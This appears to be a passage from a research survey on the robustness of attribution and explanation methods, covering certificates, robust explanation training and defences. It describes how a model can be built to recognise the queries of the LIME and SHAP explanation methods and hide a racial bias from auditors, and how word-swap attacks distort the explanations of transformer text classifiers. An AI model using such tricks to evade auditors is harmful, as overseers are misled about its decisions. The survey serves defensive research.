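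As a remedy, Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the tangent space of the data, the directions that run along the data surface. In the example, this removes the component for x₂ and leaves (1, 0) for both models. Knowing the defence doesn't help this attacker in the ideal case, because two smooth models that agree everywhere on the surface must also have the same slopes along it.

In practice, the tangent directions must be estimated from examples, and a manipulated model may match the original predictions only approximately. Both errors leave some room for manipulation. The projection also does not generally protect against attribution attacks on the input. If a perturbation moves an image along the data surface to a point where the network's slope is different, the projected gradient changes.

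### Sparsified SmoothGrad

A certificate replaces the search for a damaging perturbation with a proof that none exists within a stated budget. In 2019, Guang-He Lee and colleagues obtained one for the original gradient map of a ReLU network by calculating the distance from the image to the nearest border of its linear region. Within that distance, the gradient map is constant. But this certificate cannot extend past that border, even if the gradient on the other side is almost the same, and it works only for piecewise linear networks.

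*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* instead certifies a smoothed and thresholded map, so the network can have any structure. The method is called Sparsified SmoothGrad.

1. **Rank.** Add Gaussian noise to the image many times. For each noisy copy, compute the absolute gradient of the highest class score and rank its entries.
2. **Sparsify.** In each copy, replace the largest entries with 1 and the others with 0. The parameter τ sets the share of entries that become 1, for example 10%.
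3. **Smooth.** Average these maps. An entry's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it was among the largest.
4. **Certify.** Sort the averages and calculate how many of the top K entries must remain in the top K after any perturbation of Euclidean length at most ρ.

The last step builds on the limit for averaged scores. On the transformed scale, one entry can fall by at most ρ/σ while another rises by at most ρ/σ. An entry with average z therefore stays ahead of every entry whose average is at most

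L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ).

With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, an entry with an average of 0.80 stays ahead of every entry with an average of 0.70 or below. At least i of the top K entries are guaranteed to remain in the top K if L applied to the i-th largest average is at least the (2K − i)-th largest average.

For K = 10 and i = 7, this condition compares the 7th and 13th entries. If fewer than seven of the original top ten remained, at least four newcomers would have to enter, and at least one of them would originally have ranked 14th or lower. But the original top seven stay ahead of all entries from rank 13 down, so all seven would also be in the new top ten, which is a contradiction.

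Estimating the averages from a finite number of noisy copies adds uncertainty. With 50 copies of an ImageNet picture, each average could be off by up to 0.395 at the 95% confidence level, so two entries would need averages at least 0.79 apart to guarantee their order. The paper therefore uses 8,192 copies, reducing the possible error to 0.031. In the example above, the entry at 0.80 then stays ahead only of entries at about 0.64 or below. With 95% probability, the guarantee holds when the map computed from these copies is compared with the exact average at the perturbed image.

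Even with 8,192 copies, the certificates for ordinary SmoothGrad guaranteed almost nothing. The same was true for Quadratic SmoothGrad, a variant that averages squared gradients. With K set to 20% of all entries, its best guaranteed top-K intersection was 0.023%, or about seven entries out of 30,000.

Extreme gradient values appear to be the main cause. The certificate requires scores between 0 and 1, so a few very large entries push all the others close to zero, with hardly any gaps between them. A relaxed version of the method, which keeps graded scores for the larger entries, supports this explanation. Its certificates were nearly empty when it left the extreme values unchanged, but setting only the largest 1% of entries to 1 made them almost as good as the fully thresholded version's.

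The paper also derives a rule of setting τ to half the share of entries in the top K. With many noisy copies and a perturbation much shorter than σ, this guarantees that any entry whose median rank over the copies is K/2 or better stays in the top K.

The ImageNet certificates were computed for a ResNet-50 on 64 images, with a perturbation budget of ρ = 0.03 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, this budget changes each by about a fiftieth of one grey level on the 0–255 scale. An attacker limited to whole grey levels could change at most 58 values by one level each. Changing every value by 8/255, which is common in attribution attacks, takes about 400 times this budget.

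Under an actual attack on CIFAR-10, the relaxed version of Sparsified SmoothGrad was significantly more robust than SmoothGrad, but only about as robust as Quadratic SmoothGrad, even though the latter's ImageNet certificates had been negligible. A map can therefore be robust even when the proof is too weak to certify it. The attacker optimised perturbations on a separately trained softplus network, so a direct attack might have been stronger.

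### Limiting the angle between smoothed maps

A top-k certificate leaves out most of the map. Wang and Kong instead try to limit how much the direction of the whole map can change, measured by cosine similarity as in their earlier training loss. They present this as the first theoretical guarantee for attribution robustness, although the certificate for Sparsified SmoothGrad dates from 2019. Here too, the map is smoothed, with h(x) defined as the average of an attribution method's output over a ball of radius r around the image.

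The balls around x and x + δ overlap if the perturbation is shorter than 2r. Let V_S be the volume of one ball and V_U the volume that belongs to only one of the two. If M limits the size of the attribution map at every point, the average can change by at most M·V_U/V_S. From this, Wang and Kong derive the bound

cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) ≥ ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + M²V_U²/V_S²).

This formula can't hold for every bounded attribution method, because its lower bound on similarity is always positive, yet a smoothed map can reverse completely. For example, a function of one feature might rise with slope 1 up to x = 1 and then fall with slope −1. With r = 1, the average slope is 0.5 at x = 0.5 and −0.5 at x = 1.5. The cosine similarity between the two one-entry maps is −1, but according to the formula it should be at least 0.447. The function has the same value at both points, so requiring the same prediction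 would not exclude this case.

The formula assumes that the worst change is perpendicular to the map h(x). A change of the same length that also shortens the map can turn it further, and a change longer than the map can reverse it. Unless another condition rules out such changes, the published values are estimates rather than certificates.

Those values are modest. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.5, increasing the smoothing radius raised them from 0.30 to 0.51 for a naturally trained network and from 0.41 to 0.64 for one trained with IGR. On ImageNet, with budgets from 0.5 to 2, they were between 0.17 and 0.30 for a naturally trained ResNet-50. A cosine similarity of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of 73°, so the pixels could still be ranked very differently.

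Wang and Kong checked the MNIST values by attacking each test image 20 times, or 200,000 attacks per setting, and found no violations. This makes the formula a plausible rule of thumb for those networks, but a certificate is meant to cover attacks that nobody has tried.

The overlap between the balls also matters much less than the derivation suggests. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so even a short shift leaves two balls with almost no overlap. On MNIST, the balls share less than 5% of their volume at the most favourable setting (r = 3.5 and a budget of 0.5). On ImageNet, the overlap is almost zero throughout. The computed values therefore depend mainly on the length of the smoothed map relative to M.

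### Guarantees for single pixels

A user can't tell from a single similarity score which parts of an attribution map to trust. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) therefore certify each pixel separately. They treat the map as a segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class. The top K% of pixels are classed as "important" and the rest as "not important".

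The procedure adds Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and computes a thresholded map for each copy. If it can establish statistically that a pixel has the same class in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, it certifies that class. Otherwise it abstains. The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where τ is the required share, here 0.75. With σ = 0.15 this gives R = 0.10.

The formula follows from the same limit as the certificate for Sparsified SmoothGrad. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so a perturbation must be at least 0.67σ long to lower the share from above 75% to 50%. A perturbation within the radius therefore can't change the pixel's majority class. It could still lower that class's share below 75%, and the procedure would then abstain on the perturbed image. The guarantee covers the class that a pixel has in most noisy, thresholded maps, but not its score in the original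 map, which may change by any amount.

The method only needs the finished maps, so it works with any attribution method. Anani and colleagues compared twelve of them on five ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer:

- five that propagate information backwards through the network, among them the input gradient, IG and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP);
- five based on activation maps, among them CAM and its gradient-based variant Grad-CAM;
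- two that alter the input, namely Occlusion, which slides a mask across the image, and RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks.

They computed the maps both at the input and at the network's final spatial layer, where the maps are coarser and must be enlarged to the image's size. At the input, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. The share was close to zero for the other backward methods, including IG. Most methods did better at the final layer, since coarse regions change less under noise than individual pixels.

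Anani and colleagues checked whether the certified pixels were in the right place by arranging four pictures of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and explaining one class at a time. Their localisation score is the share of pixels certified as important that lie in the correct picture, so random placement would give 25%. With K = 10%, LRP, RISE and Occlusion scored nearly perfectly at the input, as did CAM and Grad-CAM at the final layer.

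A high certified share did not guarantee good localisation. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients, produced almost constant grid patterns. These patterns were among the most robust maps in the comparison, but their localisation was no better than chance. In one setting, the input gradient had the best localisation score of all backward methods at the input, although almost none of its pixels were certifiable. This can happen because the score is a ratio, so a few well-placed pixels are enough to make it high.

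The certified share also depends on K, which complicates comparisons. If a method ranked the pixels at random in every noisy copy, each pixel would be outside the top 10% in nine copies out of ten. With K = 10% and enough copies, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant, so this useless method would get a perfect share. With K = 50%, it would certify none. Shares at small K are therefore informative only when they separate important pixels from unimportant ones.

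The tests used 100 images that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the certified shares may be lower for more ambiguous images. The certified radius of 0.10 is also small. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 is about 120 times as long. Raising the noise to σ = 0.25 extends the radius to 0.17, but Anani and colleagues found that more noise lowered the certified share for most methods.

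Raising τ instead requires more copies. At τ = 0.95, the share dropped to zero for every method, because 100 copies are too few to establish a share above 95% with 99.9% confidence, even if they all agree. Adding copies takes especially heavy computation for RISE, which evaluates 6,000 masks per map, so 100 noisy copies already require 600,000 passes through the network.

Anani and colleagues also mention that Ao Liu and colleagues tightened Sparsified SmoothGrad's image-level top-k certificate in 2022 and extended it to other ways of measuring the perturbation.

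### Training with interval bounds

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022; published at ICLR 2023) certifies the input gradient itself, without smoothing or thresholding. The method encloses all permitted inputs in a box, with an interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε] for each feature. It then calculates which values each neuron can take and, working backward through the network, which values each entry of the gradient can take. The result is another box that contains every gradient map an attacker could produce.

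A small ReLU network shows how this works:

f = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), at x = (1, 0.95) with ε = 0.1.

The first ReLU has an input between −0.15 and 0.25, so its slope s may be 0 or 1. The second has an input between 1.85 − 0.1 = 1.75 and 2.05 + 0.1 = 2.15, so its slope is always 1. The gradient is (1 + 2s, 1 − 2s). The method treats s as any number from 0 to 1 and obtains [1, 3] for the first entry and [−1, 1] for the second.

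No attacker within the budget can push either entry outside its interval. But the box also contains combinations such as (3, 1), although the network only produces (1, 1) and (3, −1). Interval calculations don't account for the fact that both entries depend on the same ReLU. The certificate is therefore valid but may be too pessimistic, and such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

To rule out a successful attack, the method finds the point in the box furthest from the original gradient and checks whether the mean squared error between them is below a threshold. For a targeted attack, it finds the point closest to the attacker's target and checks that it is still too far away. This takes about as much computation as four forward passes. The basic version requires fully connected or convolutional layers and monotonic activation functions.

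The same technique covers small changes to the network's weights. If each weight may change by up to a fraction γ of its size, the method again computes a box that contains all possible gradients. This protects against the kind of attacker Anders and colleagues considered, but only if the modified model stays close to the original.

Because the bounds are differentiable, Wicker and colleagues can add the size of the gradient box to the training loss, so the network learns to have gradients that provably change little. They report that only their training method produced certified explanations on all six of their datasets, which ranged from financial tables to colour medical images.

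This training makes the network less flexible. Wicker and colleagues illustrate this with two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. As they enlarged the intervals used in training, the classifier became linear over larger regions and, in the extreme case, everywhere, so it couldn't follow the curved boundary between the half-moons. Like other measures based on distance, the certificate also depends on the scale of the network's output.

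*Towards Automating Model Explanations with Certified Robustness Guarantees* (Huai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead applies interval bounds to a self-explaining network. The network compresses each input into a short code and compares this code with learned prototypes, which represent typical patterns in the training data. A separate part, the importance network, scores each prototype's importance. The guarantee covers the set of k prototypes with the highest scores, not a map of pixels.

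Huai and colleagues certify this set by checking whether the smallest lower bound among the top k scores is at least as high as the largest upper bound among the others. Suppose k = 2 and the intervals of four prototypes are [0.6, 0.8], [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.45] and [0.1, 0.4]. The top two may swap places, but neither of the others can replace them, because 0.5 is greater than 0.45. During training, an extra term in the loss encourages narrower intervals, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

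The formulas start these intervals at the compressed code that enters the importance network. To cover changes to the pixels, the intervals would also have to pass through the encoder that produces the code. The guarantee also does not cover the comparison with the prototypes. Zheng and colleagues attacked this part of a self-explaining network in 2019, altering the concepts while the relevance scores barely changed.

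## Can a separate explanation model be trained to be robust?

Some explanations are small models that imitate a black box, a model whose inner workings the user can't see. A developer can train such an explanation to be robust without changing the black box. In experiments from 2020, explanations trained this way stayed accurate when the population changed. Defending against a model built to deceive explanation methods requires different techniques, which have worked in some settings and failed in others.

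### Three threats

Research on explanation models uses the word "robust" for protection against quite different problems:

| Threat | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed input | A single input, slightly | An attacker alters a scan so that its map highlights a harmless region |
| Shifted distribution | The population of inputs | A hospital relies on an explanation fitted to patients in another county |
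| Dishonest owner | The model itself | A lender's model hides its use of gender whenever an auditor examines it |

Most of the methods described so far address perturbed inputs. A defence against one threat need not help with the others.

### How LIME and SHAP work

The best-known explanation models are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Both need only the black box's outputs. For tabular data, LIME takes four steps.

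1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every feature.
2. Ask the black box for its prediction on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original.
4. Use the coefficients of the linear model as attribution scores.

The common version of SHAP also fits a linear model, but makes its copies by keeping some features and replacing the others with values from background examples. It weights the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the feature is added to a random set of the other features.

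### ROPE

An explanation can match a black box's predictions on the available data and still rely on the wrong feature. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two perfectly correlated features, x₁ and x₂. The black box predicts 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation predicts 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. Their predictions always agree if the two features always have the same value, but they would often disagree in a population where the features vary independently.

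Their method, ROPE (robust post hoc explanations), trains an explanation e to match the black box b under the worst shift δ from an allowed set:

minimise over e: max over δ of E[ℓ(e(x + δ), b(x + δ))].

Here ℓ measures disagreement, and the same δ moves every input. Each feature may move by at most δ_max, and the movements may total at most s₀. In the example, lowering x₂ alone by 0.2 at the input (0.1, 0.1) changes the black box's prediction but not the explanation's, so the objective penalises this explanation.

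The worst common shift is hard to find, so ROPE gives each input its own worst shift:

minimise over e: E[max over δ of ℓ(e(x + δ), b(x + δ))].

This quantity is never smaller than the original one, so keeping it small keeps the original small too. Suppose shift A causes a loss of 1 for the first of two people and 0 for the second, and shift B does the reverse. Either shift alone gives an average loss of ½, but if each person gets the shift that is worse for them, the average is 1.

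The new objective has the form of adversarial training, except that the target b(x + δ) can change with the input, whereas a training label stays fixed. ROPE rewards an explanation for matching the black box's outputs on nearby inputs. It never compares two attribution maps, so it does not reward an explanation for staying the same.

For logistic regression and other explanations with continuous parameters, ROPE alternates between finding a damaging shift δ and updating the explanation. A first-order approximation turns the search for δ into a linear program. If the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), with δ_max = 1 and s₀ = 2, the solution is δ = (1, −1, 0). This gradient should include the black box's response to the shift. Some black boxes in the experiments were tree ensembles, whose output changes only in jumps, so for them the gradient reflects only the explanation.

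ROPE can also produce a decision set, a collection of rules such as "if age is at least 45, predict high risk". Rules have no gradient, so ROPE draws random shifts and counts a rule as wrong for an input if the black box's prediction differs from the rule's under any of them. A local search then selects a limited number of rules that cover many inputs and are rarely wrong. To preserve a mathematical guarantee for this search, ROPE checks only at the unshifted input whether a rule applies. ROPE can therefore count the example rule as wrong for a 45-year-old because of a shift to 44, where the rule no longer applies.

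### Fidelity in a new population

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on about 31,000 defendants from two US state courts, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two Californian counties. They built each explanation with data from one place and tested it on data from the other. Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the explanation and the black box make the same prediction. Each cell gives the fidelity in the original place and then in the new one, when the black box is a five-layer neural network. MUSE is an older method that explains a model with rules.

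| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression per subgroup | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, one decision set per subgroup | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

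ROPE with one decision set per subgroup had the highest fidelity throughout and beat the best older method by 9 to 12 points in the new place. The pattern was similar for three other types of black box. The single logistic regression lost very little fidelity, but its fidelity was low to begin with, and on the school data it only equalled LIME after the shift.

The comparison puts LIME and SHAP at a disadvantage compared with ordinary use. They normally fit a new linear model to every input, but here a few of their models had to cover the whole dataset, and each input's explanation came from the model fitted to the nearest representative input. The experiment also lacks a version of ROPE trained without shifts, so it can't separate the effect of the worst-case objective from the effect of fitting each model to a whole subgroup.

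To measure stability, Lakkaraju and colleagues added random noise to an entire dataset and fitted the explanations again. ROPE's explanations before and after were 18% to 21% more alike than those of the other methods. An attribution attack would instead change one input without refitting the explanation. If the explanation is a single linear model, such an attack can't alter its coefficients, which are the same for every input. With one model per subgroup, however, a tiny change can move an input into a subgroup with quite different coefficients.

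### A model that recognises the auditor

LIME and SHAP assume that the black box treats their queries like any other input. Many of these queries are unrealistic, because adding noise or replacing features one by one ignores how the features depend on each other. For example, SHAP might combine an age of 18 with ten years in prison.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest owner can exploit this. The owner combines a biased model, a harmless model and a detector of unrealistic inputs:

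- if x looks real, return the biased model's prediction;
- otherwise, return the harmless model's prediction.

To train the detector, the owner applies the sampling procedure of LIME or SHAP to real data and fits a random forest to distinguish the resulting samples from the real data. The model then makes biased decisions about real people but mostly harmless ones on the explanation method's samples.

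One dataset, COMPAS, covers 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased model predicted that African-American defendants would reoffend and that nobody else would. The harmless model used a random feature unrelated to race. In one example, LIME gave race a score of −0.42 for the openly biased model. After the attack, race scored 0 and the unrelated feature scored 0.42.

When the attack on LIME used one harmless feature, it moved that feature to first place for every test input from COMPAS and from Communities and Crime, a dataset about US communities, and for 91% of the loan applicants in the German Credit dataset. The attack on SHAP removed the sensitive feature from first place for 84% of inputs on COMPAS, 100% on Communities and Crime, and 85% on German Credit.

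When the attack targeted SHAP, the combined model didn't always match the biased one on real inputs, because the detector misclassified some of them as queries. The two models agreed on 91% of real inputs from COMPAS, 80% from German Credit and 75% from Communities and Crime. When the attack targeted LIME, they agreed on 100% in all three datasets. The attack on LIME needed a fairly accurate detector, with an F1 score of about 0.8 (1 is perfect), but then worked almost completely. The attack on SHAP began to work at a score of about 0.45, though its success grew more gradually as the detector improved.

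ROPE also queries shifted inputs, so a detector might recognise it too. But ROPE's objective includes the unshifted inputs, so contradictory answers should at least lower its fidelity. Lakkaraju and colleagues left attacks on ROPE to future work.

### Sampling closer to the data

More realistic queries are harder for the detector to recognise. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which weights a background example at distance D from the input by exp(−D²/σ²). With σ = 1, an example at distance 0.5 counts about 42 times as much as one at distance 2. Values from similar people produce more plausible combinations, which the detector is more likely to classify as real.

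Ghalebikesabi and colleagues repeated the attack on COMPAS for 10 randomly chosen people. The unrelated feature had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the total attribution than with ordinary SHAP. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small.

Neighbourhood SHAP compares an input with similar inputs instead of the whole population, so its scores also have a different meaning. In a model of daily bike rentals, ordinary SHAP gave a hot day's temperature a positive score, since warm weather generally brings more rentals. Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative score, since extra heat slightly reduces rentals among similarly hot days. As σ approaches zero, all the scores do too, which limits how local the sampling can usefully be.

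Local sampling doesn't stabilise the scores under small input changes, and it can make them more variable where data are sparse. To stabilise them, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose a separate method, Smoothed SHAP, which averages the SHAP scores of neighbouring inputs. They prove an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant that falls as the neighbourhood grows. But if the scores being averaged come from ordinary SHAP, they still depend on queries that a model built to deceive can detect.

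*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) replaces the sampling in LIME and SHAP with data generators that learn how features depend on each other. The most effective one, TreeEnsemble, builds a random forest from the data and creates new examples by following paths through its trees. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first, in attacks with one harmless feature. In the last column, the owner also used TreeEnsemble to train the detector.

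| Method and dataset | Ordinary sampling | TreeEnsemble | TreeEnsemble on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 42.6% | 92.9% | 20.2% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 9.9% | 28.0% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18.0% | 23.5% | 0% |

TreeEnsemble protected LIME almost completely on two datasets but failed on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that this dataset's 100 features are too interdependent. Some are population shares that must add up to 1, and a generator is unlikely to reproduce such constraints exactly. SHAP remained vulnerable because it inserts generated values into a real input, which can still create unrealistic combinations.

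Better sampling made the owner give up much of the discrimination on COMPAS, even where the low figures in the last column show that SHAP revealed little of the rest. The model built to deceive SHAP applied its biased rule to 80% of real test defendants when its detector had learned from ordinary samples, but to only 43% when it had learned from TreeEnsemble samples. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja add that a few revealing explanations are enough to alert an auditor. An auditor would soon find one where the figure is 20%, but could not find any where it is 0%.

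### Checking the answers

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) looks for suspicious answers instead of making the queries more realistic. The auditor collects real examples and records the black box's predictions for them. A nearest-neighbour method called KNN-CAD then compares the answer to each query with the predictions for the most similar real examples. If the black box predicts high risk for nearly all the neighbouring defendants but low risk for the query, the answer looks abnormal. The auditor uses the real examples' abnormality scores to set the threshold for an alarm.

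CAD-Detect compares the scores of real examples and queries to decide whether the black box as a whole is deceptive. CAD-Defend judges the queries individually, so it can correct the explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer report that both methods detected the deception and exposed the hidden features for LIME and SHAP on real-world data.

The approach needs real examples close to the queries. Far from the data, the nearest neighbours reveal little about what an honest model would predict, and an honest model may behave erratically there too. In 2025, researchers were still proposing defences, such as *SHLIME*, against the attack by Slack and colleagues.

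### An explainer that copies another network's maps

*Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment* (Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step method for training a network, called an explainer, to produce attribution maps for image classifiers directly.

1. Adversarially train a network f′ with the same architecture as the classifier f.
2. Compute SmoothGrad maps A′(x) from f′.
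3. Train f together with the explainer e, which turns the features h(x) from f's last convolutional layer into a map, by minimising

L(x) + λ‖e(h(x)) − A′(x)‖₂.

Here L is the classification loss of f, and λ is 0.35. f changes during training, whereas the black box in ROPE stays fixed. After training, producing a map takes only a forward pass. This took 9 milliseconds in the paper's timing test, compared with 19 for the input gradient and 1,385 for IG.

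Zeng and colleagues tested the maps by replacing the highest-scored pixels with a constant and training a new network on the altered images. Lower accuracy means the removed pixels were more useful. With 80% of the pixels replaced on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54.9% for the explainer's maps, 63.7% for the maps of f′, 80.0% for ordinary input gradients and 82.2% for random scores. When the explainer was trained on the maps of a naturally trained network instead, accuracy was 81.5%, almost as high as for random scores, so the first explainer's success depended on copying f′.

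This dependence makes it unclear which model's behaviour the map describes. The user receives predictions from f, but the explainer learns to show what f′ responds to. Suppose f recognises cows mainly by the grass around them, while f′ recognises them by their outline. An explainer that matched its targets perfectly would highlight the outline without showing f's reliance on grass. Such a difference is plausible because Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

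They argue that the explainer is closely tied to f because it uses f's features, and show that its map changes when noise replaces the weights in f's last block. But replacing the weights also scrambles the explainer's input, which would disrupt even an explainer that merely located the object. The pixel-replacement test can't show whether f used certain pixels either, because it measures how well a new network performs without them.

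The tests included no attribution attack. Training matches the maps only at the training images and doesn't search for damaging perturbations around them, so the explainer may not be as stable as f′. It may even be easier to attack than a gradient map, because its map is an ordinary network output and an attacker needs only first derivatives and no softplus substitute.

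## Do these methods carry over to text and transformers?

Researchers developed most of the training methods above for images, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text has no direct equivalent because changing a word means replacing it with another. In a 2023 study, penalizing attribution changes still worked for text classifiers when word swaps replaced pixel changes. The evidence is more mixed for attention weights, which many people treat as an explanation of a transformer's output. In image transformers, training that made gradients more stable often made attention maps less stable.

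### Swapping words instead of shifting pixels

A text classifier first turns each word or word fragment (a token) into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The rest of the network is differentiable in these numbers, so input gradients and IG work as before, and adding up the scores across a word's embedding gives one score per word. But an attacker can't move along the gradient in small steps, because almost no point between two embeddings corresponds to a word. The attacker instead has to search over substitutions, with a budget that limits the share of words that may change.

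Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, carry out this search as follows.

1. Blank out each word in turn and measure how much the attribution map changes. Rank the words by this change.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping very common ones such as "the". Collect 15 candidates from a set of word embeddings that places synonyms close together, and drop any that are a different part of speech.
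3. Try each candidate. Among those that preserve the predicted class, keep the one that changes the map most.
4. Go on to the next word until the share of replaced words reaches the limit.

The distance between maps is the Pearson measure from FAR. The attack only queries the model for predictions and maps, so it needs no second derivatives or softplus substitute.

The group attacked six architectures, including the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on five datasets of news articles and reviews. The attack lowered the correlation between original and attacked maps in every case. In one film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" reduced the correlation between the IG maps to 0.18. No architecture was clearly more robust than the others for input gradients or IG. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of which word to replace. Replacing words in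 random order weakened the attack only slightly, but choosing synonyms at random made it little better than a fully random attack.

An attacker doesn't need access to the model. Ivankay and colleagues compiled lists of the most frequent replacements from earlier attacks, such as "decent" for "good", and applied them to new texts without querying the classifier. This also lowered the correlation, though less than an attack on the model itself did.

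### When do two texts mean the same?

For images, a small ε is good evidence that a person would see no difference, but for text, a small share of replaced words is much weaker evidence of this. The replacement lists include "whopping" for "great" and "goldman" for "reuters". In a headline about US bases in Romania, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", a different politician, so a changed explanation may be correct.

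Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. Ivankay and colleagues compared whole-sentence embeddings and found similarities above 0.7 in most cases, but *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows that the similarity of word embeddings does not easily reveal some types of invalid substitution. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022), a synonym attack succeeded 67.1% of the time, replacing 1.6 words on average. It also changed the meaning of 5.6% of the test samples and the predicted label of 9.0%. One substitution replaced "last", meaning "previous", with "endure".

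*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) therefore builds the closeness of the texts into the measure of robustness:

r(s) = max d(A(s̃), A(s)) / d_s(s̃, s), over nearby texts s̃ with the same prediction.

Here A(s) is the attribution map of text s, d is the distance between maps, and d_s is the distance in meaning between texts. The measure r adapts the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to text, and a lower r means the attributions are more robust.

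### Robust training on biomedical text

In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) apply this measure to medical text, where general-purpose synonym lists miss much of the vocabulary. Their attack gets candidate replacement words from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. They chose this model separately for each dataset. On cancer abstracts, PubMedBERT's top five predictions included the hidden word 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the general model DistilBERT. They compute d_s with a second language model, tuned to measure the similarity of clinical sentences.

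The study covers three datasets:

- Drug Reviews, with 215,063 patient reviews that a RoBERTa model sorts into five levels of satisfaction;
- Hallmarks of Cancer, with 1,852 abstracts that a BioLinkBERT model labels with up to ten biological traits of tumours;
- MIMIC-III, with 59,647 hospital discharge summaries that a Clinical-Longformer model labels with the 50 most common diagnosis codes.

A text in the last two datasets can have several labels. The attack must then preserve the whole set of predicted labels, and the map is the sum of the maps for each predicted label.

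Ivankay and colleagues compare ordinary fine-tuning with two defences, adversarial training and FAR. Adversarial training uses word swaps that raise the classification loss L. FAR works much as it does for images, with a weighted sum of L and the change in the IG map, but its search uses the word-swapping attack instead of gradient steps and doesn't require the prediction to stay the same.

The table gives the cosine similarity between maps before and after the attack, which could replace up to 5% of the words (0.5% on MIMIC-III).

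| Dataset | Training | Input gradient | DeepLIFT | IG | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer | Natural | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| | Adversarial | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| | FAR | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Drug Reviews | Natural | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| | Adversarial | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| | FAR | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| MIMIC-III | Natural | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
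| | Adversarial | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

FAR gave the most stable maps wherever the group tested it, even for attribution methods it had not trained on. On Drug Reviews, adversarial training hardly improved IG's similarity, while FAR raised it from 0.48 to 0.86. Attention weights are never negative, so two attention maps can't have a similarity below 0, and the score of 0.70 for attention can't be compared directly with the 0.00 for IG.

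FAR lowered the constant r by 38% to 76%. For IG on Hallmarks of Cancer, r fell from 2.2 to 0.8. But r can also fall when the maps are almost as fragile as before. For DeepLIFT on MIMIC-III, adversarial training lowered r from 2.9 to 1.9, although the similarity of the maps only rose from 0.08 to 0.12. Most of the drop came from the denominator, because the attack made more noticeable edits, which lowered the similarity of the texts from 0.84 to 0.77.

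The effect on accuracy depended on the dataset. On Drug Reviews, accuracy rose from 90% to 92% with either defence. On Hallmarks of Cancer, FAR lowered it only from 95% to 92%, but most labels don't apply to most abstracts, so a classifier can achieve high accuracy by leaving them out. The F1 score, which doesn't reward this, fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

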